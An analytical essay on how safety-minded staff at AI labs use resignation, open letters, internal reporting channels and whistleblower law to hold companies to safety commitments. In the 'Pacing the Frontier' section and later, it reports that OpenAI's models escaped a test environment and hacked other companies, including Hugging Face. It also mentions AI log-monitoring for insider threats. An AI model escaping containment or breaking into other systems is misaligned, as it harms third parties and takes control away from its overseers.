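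Turner raised his objections first and resigned when that failed. His complaint was concrete, since anyone with access to the contract could check whether it contained the restrictions he wanted. However, he was objecting to the absence of a promise about military use, whereas the Frontier Safety Framework deals mainly with dangerous model capabilities. His case fits the 2019 survey in which many machine-learning researchers called autonomous weapons work a reason to resign. Researchers may find it easier to rule out a particular customer than to decide what level of risk is unacceptable.

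Two more of the company's safety researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, spoke out in mid-September, about a week after Coxon. Chughtai warned that AI could "kill us all" and that progress might be outpacing alignment research (Kanchwala, 2026, *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*). Engels, who had worked on the AGI safety team, expected that AI could cause "immense harm" within five years (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’*).

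Chughtai was worried about the path the technology was taking by default but was optimistic that people could still develop it safely. He moved to BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people in AI safety, according to 凤凰网's *又一位研究员发布离职警告 谷歌前员工：AI可能害死所有人* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. His departure was therefore partly a choice about where he could do the most good. Google did not immediately comment.

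### The cases compared

| Who left | Main complaint | Promise at issue | Known cost to the person | What the company did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Lost trust in the leadership | None at the time; later, a plan from 2022 | Risked about $2 million in shares but kept them | Dropped its exit terms after press reports |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI, May 2024 | None stated | None | Not known | Disbanded the team he had co-led |
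| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had too little priority and computing power | The 20% pledge, by implication; an exact figure on vague terms | Not known | Disbanded the team and set up a safety committee |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Difficulty of acting on one's values | None | Not known | Published its new RSP, as already planned |
| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind, July 2026 | Pentagon deal without the limits he wanted | None; he wanted specific restrictions | Not known | Not known |
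| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Race to superintelligence | None | All his Anthropic shares, two months before vesting | Chief executive called for an industry slowdown |
| Bilal Chughtai, Google DeepMind, September 2026 | Pace of AI and unsolved alignment | None in news reports | Not known | No immediate comment |
| Josh Engels, Google DeepMind, September 2026 | Severe harm within five years | None in news reports | Not known | Not known |

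These are only the departures that made the news, and reporters are more likely to cover a dramatic warning than an objection to a safety framework's wording. A researcher who left over a weakened threshold might have told only a few friends. Even so, if many safety-minded researchers were leaving because of the text of safety frameworks, at least one of those who left publicly would probably have mentioned it.

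Leike's case is also the only one in which a departing employee complained about something a company had publicly promised in numerical terms. This fits the idea that companies are easier to punish for breaking precise promises, but it is a single case, and it took a journalist with six anonymous sources to connect the complaint to the promise.

OpenAI's most damaging resignations came earlier, around the end of 2020, when Anthropic's founders left because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety, as Lazzaro describes. By September 2026, investors were expected to value Anthropic at almost twice as much as OpenAI. Nobody at OpenAI could have foreseen the full damage, but its leaders have since seen what can happen when a group of safety-minded people leaves together, though most people who resign alone can do far less harm.

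Lazzaro also suggests that engineers may leave a careless company for a more selfish reason, the fear of being blamed if its AI causes harm. This could make resignations more common among people who don't think of themselves as safety-minded. But they would probably leave after a public disaster, when a promise to prevent it no longer matters.

### Does exit silence the people a company most needs to hear?

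Hirschman saw that exit can protect a badly run organisation. His example was the Nigerian railway, which kept providing poor service even though lorries competed with it. The customers who cared most about quality switched to lorries, so the railway lost the people most likely to complain. The lost income had little effect on it because it could rely on public money.

A frontier developer with plenty of investors could be in a similar position. People who leave over safety are often the ones who know what a proper test looks like and would notice if the company skipped one. Kahn's sources said that once Sutskever had gone, nobody on the Superalignment team had enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Most also said the worst shortages came after he stopped coming to work. His absence seems to have made the pledge easier to break, though he hadn't left in protest at the breach.

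Departures can also change what the remaining staff believe. Kokotajlo warned that which views seem reasonable inside a company depends partly on what the majority thinks. If fourteen of thirty safety researchers leave, the other sixteen may doubt their own judgement, especially when everyone around them has a financial reason to think the company should win the race.

Former employees keep some influence. They can brief journalists, advise lawmakers or testify in court, as several of OpenAI's did, and they can speak more freely than employees who still depend on the company for their salaries. But their knowledge goes out of date, so someone who left in 2024 can't tell whether the company ran the right tests on its latest model.

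Supporters of exit can reply that it works mainly as a threat. If executives expect their best researchers to resign over a broken promise, they may keep the promise. Hirschman thought that complaints carry more weight when the people making them could plausibly leave. The argument is hard to test, because a threat that succeeds produces no resignations to count. OpenAI's staff helped to bring Altman back within days in November 2023 by rebelling against the board, so executives have good reason to take the threat of mass departures seriously. But the staff used their power to reinstate a chief executive, and safety-focused board members lost their seats.

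A threat to resign also becomes weaker once people carry it out. Suppose ten members of a safety team would leave over a serious breach, and each departure would cost the company $10 million (the figures are invented). If breaking the promise would save $80 million, a company that foresees all ten departures will keep it. A company that expects only five will break it and lose $100 million when all ten leave. But it won't face the same threat next time, because those people have gone, unless it needs to hire more people like them.

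So the more a company depends on safety-minded researchers, the weaker the objection and the stronger the reply. Anthropic probably depends on them most. It has dozens of experienced safety researchers, and losing them all at once would damage its research and reputation. But it hires far more people than it loses, so it can easily absorb a few resignations at a time.

The threat of resignation also works better if everyone knows in advance what would trigger it. OpenAI had promised Leike's team a figure but no schedule, so the team's members could never agree on a date by which the promise had been broken. If OpenAI had promised 5% a year and published what it delivered, its first report would have been due in July 2024. The team could have warned that its members would resign together if the company fell short, and the executives who were turning down its requests would have had to take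 that into account.

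## Open letters, internal reporting and the bargaining power of staff

A team that threatens to resign together is still trying to change the company, which is what Hirschman meant by voice. Voice can be as mild as a question at a staff meeting or as drastic as a strike. At AI companies it has mostly consisted of open letters and internal complaints.

Employees find it easier to protest together if they share a standard. A written promise can provide one, because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that the company promised a test and didn't run it. Employees also need to feel safe from retaliation, since a manager can fire a critic or stop giving them interesting work.

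Staff also need bargaining power. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) uses a definition from labour economics, in which each side's power depends on how much loss it can impose on the other by refusing a deal and how well it can bear its own losses. A company can ignore even a well-founded complaint from staff it can quickly replace.

### Open letters since 2023

| Letter | Signers | Main demand | Written promise cited | What followed |
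|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff to the board, November 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 employees | Reinstate Sam Altman and resign | None, only the company's mission | Altman returned within days |
| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Freedom to raise concerns about risk | None; it asked for new promises | Anthropic's policy and California law now contain some similar protections |
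| Letter on OpenAI's restructuring, April 2025 | About 30 people, including former employees | Keep the nonprofit in control | OpenAI's certificate of incorporation | OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Nearly 900 at Google and OpenAI | Refuse to let the Pentagon use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing | None in news reports | Both companies signed Pentagon deals |
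| Google staff to the chief executive, April 2026 | Close to 600, later about 1,000 | Refuse classified military work | None in news reports | Google signed a classified deal the same day |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,134 on the first day, 1,324 by 2 August | US support for international tools to slow AI if necessary | None | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

"A Right to Warn" carried little bargaining power because it had only thirteen signatories, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and some of them had already left their companies. Platformer reported their complaint that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking about risks. They wanted AI companies to stop silencing critics, welcome open criticism, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators, and not retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.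 Anthropic's RSP now includes anonymous reporting and limits on non-disparagement agreements, though there is no evidence that the letter was the reason.

Signers of the 2025 letter on OpenAI's restructuring wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee OpenAI's nonprofit. They argued that the plan was "contrary to the Certificate", the founding document that sets out the nonprofit's charitable purpose, as Fortune reported. The following month, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and said it had talked to both attorneys general. The letter was one of several pressures on OpenAI, including Musk's lawsuit over the same plan. But its signers could cite a binding text and appeal to officials with the power to enforce it, which employees can seldom do with a safety framework.

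### When OpenAI's staff defeated its board

The most successful letter is also the hardest to reconcile with the hope that staff power will make AI safer, because it was directed against a board that had a duty to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its investors. On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, most of the staff signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the board brought Altman back and resigned. Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

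The employees had enormous bargaining power because OpenAI was worth very little without them. They had little reason to fear retaliation, since senior managers had signed too. Their demand to bring back one man was clear enough that they did not need a written promise.

Many employees also had a financial reason to sign. They expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. But the board had explained its decision badly, so even someone who cared only about the mission could have concluded that the board was wrecking the company for no good reason. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman and later left to found a company devoted to safe AI, also signed the letter.

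Employees' bargaining power serves whatever most of them want. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used it to overrule the board members whose job was to restrain the company. A board that wants to delay a risky model may therefore also have to persuade the employees.

### Letters about the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose because it wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", employees at Google and OpenAI asked their own companies to refuse the same two uses. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. A coalition of unions and other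 groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft published a similar appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

The Decoder reported that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was working on a contract with the same limits that Anthropic wanted. OpenAI had a deal within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. By then, nearly 900 people had signed or were about to sign the letter. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI seemed to have agreed to terms that Anthropic had rejected.

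OpenAI's staff and customers won some concessions. After dissent inside the company and a boycott of ChatGPT, Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

Google's staff achieved less with their letter of 27 April, in which close to 600 of them asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. DeepMind employees organised the letter, and more than 18 signers held senior posts, according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026). Google signed its classified deal the same day, Common Dreams reported.

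The employees asked Google to refuse all classified work because otherwise, they wrote, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge" (extracts from the letter in Quartz, 2026). The Next Web explains that a classified network has no connection to Google's own systems, so the company can't see what users ask the model or what it answers. Neither Google nor its staff could therefore have checked whether a promise to forbid certain uses was being kept, but anyone with access to Google's contracts could have checked a promise to refuse classified work.

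After an earlier employee revolt in 2018, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It removed the pledge from its website in February 2025. Keeping the pledge might not have changed the outcome of the 2026 protest, but it would have let employees argue about whether Google was keeping its word instead of what it ought to do.

Colleagues' support also had limits. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, an essay by a former researcher, describes months of asking respected senior people to act, nearly all of whom declined. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist at the time, and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI did sign a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Signing took some courage, but it didn't require Google to give up a contract.

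### Pacing the Frontier

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies. A week later, employees of several frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down.

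akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a GitHub copy of the public list of signers from the first day, has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate that the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and DeepMind. The estimate was based on LinkedIn staff numbers that included people in sales and other non-research jobs, so the share among researchers was probably higher.

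The high share at Anthropic fits its reputation for employing safety-minded people. But Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders also signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. Employees who signed were publicly agreeing with management, which takes less courage than opposing it.

The letter is also hard to treat as pressure on the companies because some of its signers are senior. It presents competition as the obstacle, since each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that, according to experts, the companies want a neutral body to verify that everyone is slowing down. This is reasonable, but it moves responsibility from employers to governments.

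The signers could have cited OpenAI's pledge to pause development at the "critical" threshold in its own framework until it had better controls. Nolan notes that several outside experts thought the hacking might have crossed that threshold. A letter asking whether OpenAI was keeping its pledge would have directly tested a safety commitment, but it would probably have lost the support of OpenAI's leaders.

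Mowshowitz praises the letter for saying about as much as it could without losing important signers. He accepts that its phrase about the need to "address emerging risks" is deliberately ambiguous. Nate Soares of MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, called that ambiguity "mealy-mouthed", since readers might think of today's security problems while signers were thinking of human extinction. Employees who write letters face much the same choice as companies that write safety frameworks. Vague wording brings in people who disagree with one another, but makes it hard to tell later whether anyone has met the demand.

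It is too early to credit the letter with much. Around the same time, Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but he was reacting to the hack. Anthropic's pause on general releases, which Eadicicco reported in November, also followed months of other pressure. Some signers evidently wanted more than the letter offered. Jacob Coxon, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels were on the first day's list and had left their companies within two months.

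The share of signers who gave their names is a rough measure of how much employees feared being identified. About half of the early signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" gave their names, as did about two-thirds of those who wrote to Pichai and 76% of those on the first day's list for "Pacing the Frontier". People seem to have been more willing to give their names when their bosses agreed with them, but 267 people still signed "Pacing the Frontier" anonymously, even though chief executives and chief scientists had signed it. The comparison is loose, because the letters drew on different companies and some people may have feared the government more than their employer.

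### How a complaint travels inside Anthropic

Open letters are rare, and most safety problems are too small or too secret to raise in one. Some safety frameworks give staff a routine way to object. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the internal advisory group's recommendations, with limits on sensitive details. They can also report suspected violations under a separate company policy.

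*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described an executive risk officer in detail. The scores cover written commitments, so a company with good unwritten habits could do better in practice.

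Anthropic sets out its procedure in the current RSP:

1. Experts inside the company draft a Risk Report and ask colleagues to look for gaps and weak arguments.
2. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive this feedback with the report. After they decide, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive both documents too.
3. An employee who suspects a breach of the policy can report it, anonymously or by name, and can choose between recipients. One is an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, a board member must be among the recipients.
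4. The company promptly investigates, keeps a record, and corrects the problem if it finds that the report was right.
5. The board hears about all such reports every quarter, including those the company rejected. It hears at once about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, and Anthropic may then also tell the public.

An objection to a Risk Report should therefore reach the directors in writing even if the chief executive disagrees with it. In February 2026, Anthropic also gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This is useful when the text is unclear, because asking is less hostile than alleging a violation.

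The procedure still leaves Anthropic to judge its own compliance. The Responsible Scaling Officer both interprets the RSP and is responsible for carrying it out. Public notice of a confirmed breach is optional, so outsiders may never learn of one. Anthropic promises to protect people from retaliation, but the RSP names no outside body that could enforce this, and an employee left off a good project would find it hard to prove that retaliation was the reason.

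AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, reviewed an earlier version of Anthropic's reporting policy. It pointed out that the policy covered only suspected breaches of the RSP, while other misconduct came under unpublished policies. An employee who thinks the company is taking a terrible risk while following the RSP has no breach to report. Such cases have probably become more likely since February 2026, when Anthropic turned many of the RSP's requirements into recommendations for the whole industry.

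### What an employee could report

Suppose an Anthropic employee sees that only 150 people received the latest unredacted Risk Report, when the RSP requires at least 200. The employee can attach the distribution list to a complaint, and the list shows the shortfall without any need for interpretation. Anthropic then either sends out more copies or admits that it broke the rule.

Under a vaguer clause, Anthropic "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes to the safeguards described in a Risk Report do not significantly increase the risk. Suppose an employee discovers that a team switched off a filter for a large customer four months ago and never switched it back on. The employee can prove that this happened, but to prove a breach, they would have to show that nobody tried hard enough to limit the risk and that the risk grew significantly. The team could reply that it had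 considered the matter carefully and that the customer was trustworthy.

The employee might do better to wait for the next Risk Report. Anthropic has to describe noteworthy changes to its safeguards in that report, and an omission is easier to prove than a feeble attempt, although someone still has to decide which changes are noteworthy. The wait could last months, and the filter would stay off during that time.

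The rule about 200 copies is easy to enforce but only distantly related to the danger itself. Anthropic has tried precise rules more closely related to it. Its first RSP called for a sixfold safety margin in its tests, to allow for models trained with more computing power. In its review of the first year, Anthropic disclosed that tests in one field had not been designed to establish that margin. It said its methods could not support such confident predictions, and it replaced the number with more general requirements. Employees would have much less to report under these requirements than under the old rule, which would have let them report the lapse.

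### What the law adds

California's SB 53 makes the existence of a safety framework less informative to job seekers, but it gives employees more leverage. Large developers must follow the frameworks they publish, so an employee who notices a breach may have evidence of a violation of state law. Stelling and colleagues caution that it is unclear what would legally count as a violation. This uncertainty matters most for vague clauses, where a company can argue that its conduct fits the text.

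Employees are also often the only people who can tell whether a company has broken SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company announced that it had finished a test before releasing a model, but actually ran the test a week after the release, the engineer who ran it would know the statement was false, while outsiders would have no way to check.

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees who report concerns to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. Those who report such a danger don't need to identify a broken promise, so the law covers some cases that Anthropic's own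 procedure does not. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation.

SB 53's whistleblower protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining engineer who discovered a danger might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a suspected violation of a statute, so the gap is mainly for reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal. SB 53 also doesn't protect people who go to the press. The public learned about OpenAI's exit agreements and its Superalignment team's shortage of computing power from people who did so.

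European law is broader in some respects. Companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act have to give their frameworks to the AI Office. The EU's whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the Act. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and in some circumstances it protects people who go public. But a person still needs a breach to report, and vague wording makes breaches harder to identify under EU law as well as California's.

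*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), issued by the sponsors of three state laws, calls recent hacking by AI agents "a warning shot to us all". OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had already detected it and told the police. If a model misbehaved only inside its own developer's systems, outsiders might be able to learn of it only from an employee.

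### Shared culture and scarce talent

Legal protection makes complaining safer, but it doesn't make a company give in. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, studied why some protests by AI researchers and other technology workers between 2013 and 2019 had succeeded. He concluded that the workers' influence came from their shared culture and the scarcity of people with their skills.

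Researchers at different companies attended the same few conferences, read the same papers and had similar ideas about professional responsibility, so they could organise quickly. In April 2018, fifty of them announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a research centre's links with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons.

AI researchers' objections carried weight because the researchers were scarce. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, advised them to "vote with their feet", because there weren't enough of them to go around. Belfield also cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers in general.

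Belfield's best example is Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April 2018, several resigned, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield thought employees' influence might not last. Universities were training more specialists, and a larger community might be less united. Companies might also come to need fewer highly skilled people if they moved from doing research to applying existing results.

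The events of 2026 support parts of Belfield's analysis. Employees of rival companies still organised together within days, so their shared culture had survived years of rapid hiring. Belfield also expected companies that sell to the public to be more sensitive to protest, and OpenAI softened its position after customers joined the protest. But Google, which also sells to the public, kept its Pentagon contract, and the letter against it gathered only about a third as many signatures as the 2018 letter.

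Laura Nolan, a former Google engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees across the industry. She also said that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the 2018 revolt. Belfield had credited tools like these with helping employees organise. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues didn't know about the Pentagon deal because Google had never clearly told them.

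Giving in to employees had also become riskier for Google. In 2018 it lost a contract by doing so, but in 2026 the Pentagon had just labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered military contractors to stop using its products. Google might have refused its employees even if they had been as hard to replace as ever, so the comparison with Maven can't show how much their bargaining power had fallen.

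### When AI does the research

Belfield expected any new supply of talent to come from universities, online courses and coding bootcamps. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its Claude models wrote the large majority of the code going into its own software. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune thought that automation was already making protests like the one against Maven harder to organise. That may be right, but no one has measured how automation affects staff influence, and in 2026 it coincided with layoffs and a more aggressive Pentagon.

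Automation could increase some employees' bargaining power for a while. If AI writes most of the code, a company may depend more on the few people who decide what to build and can tell when the results are wrong. Losing one of them would then stop more work than before. Other engineers would become easier to replace, so a protest by hundreds of ordinary employees might have less influence than an objection from ten senior ones. Many of those senior employees also hold the most shares.

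Anthropic's RSP describes a point at which researchers would no longer be scarce. A model can cross the threshold for automated research by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs", which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If those employees cost $2 billion a year (an invented figure), AI systems that did the same work for $10 billion would meet the definition. If the researchers then walked out, the company could carry on, but it would pay an extra $8 billion a year. The researchers would therefore still have some bargaining power, and would lose more of it as the systems became cheaper.

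Once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic also plans to have AI search the central logs of its development work for security threats, including "concerning behavior by insiders", whether human or AI. This is reasonable because one employee with access to a very capable model could do great harm. But the same searches might also expose who had been collecting evidence for a complaint. Anonymous reporting would then depend on strict limits on who can search the logs and why, and the RSP does not set any.

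A loss of bargaining power among staff would not always be bad for safety. In November 2023, OpenAI's board gave way because it could not run the company without its employees. If AI systems could keep the research going, a board would find it easier to dismiss a reckless chief executive over the objections of staff, but a reckless chief executive would also find it easier to ignore a safety team.
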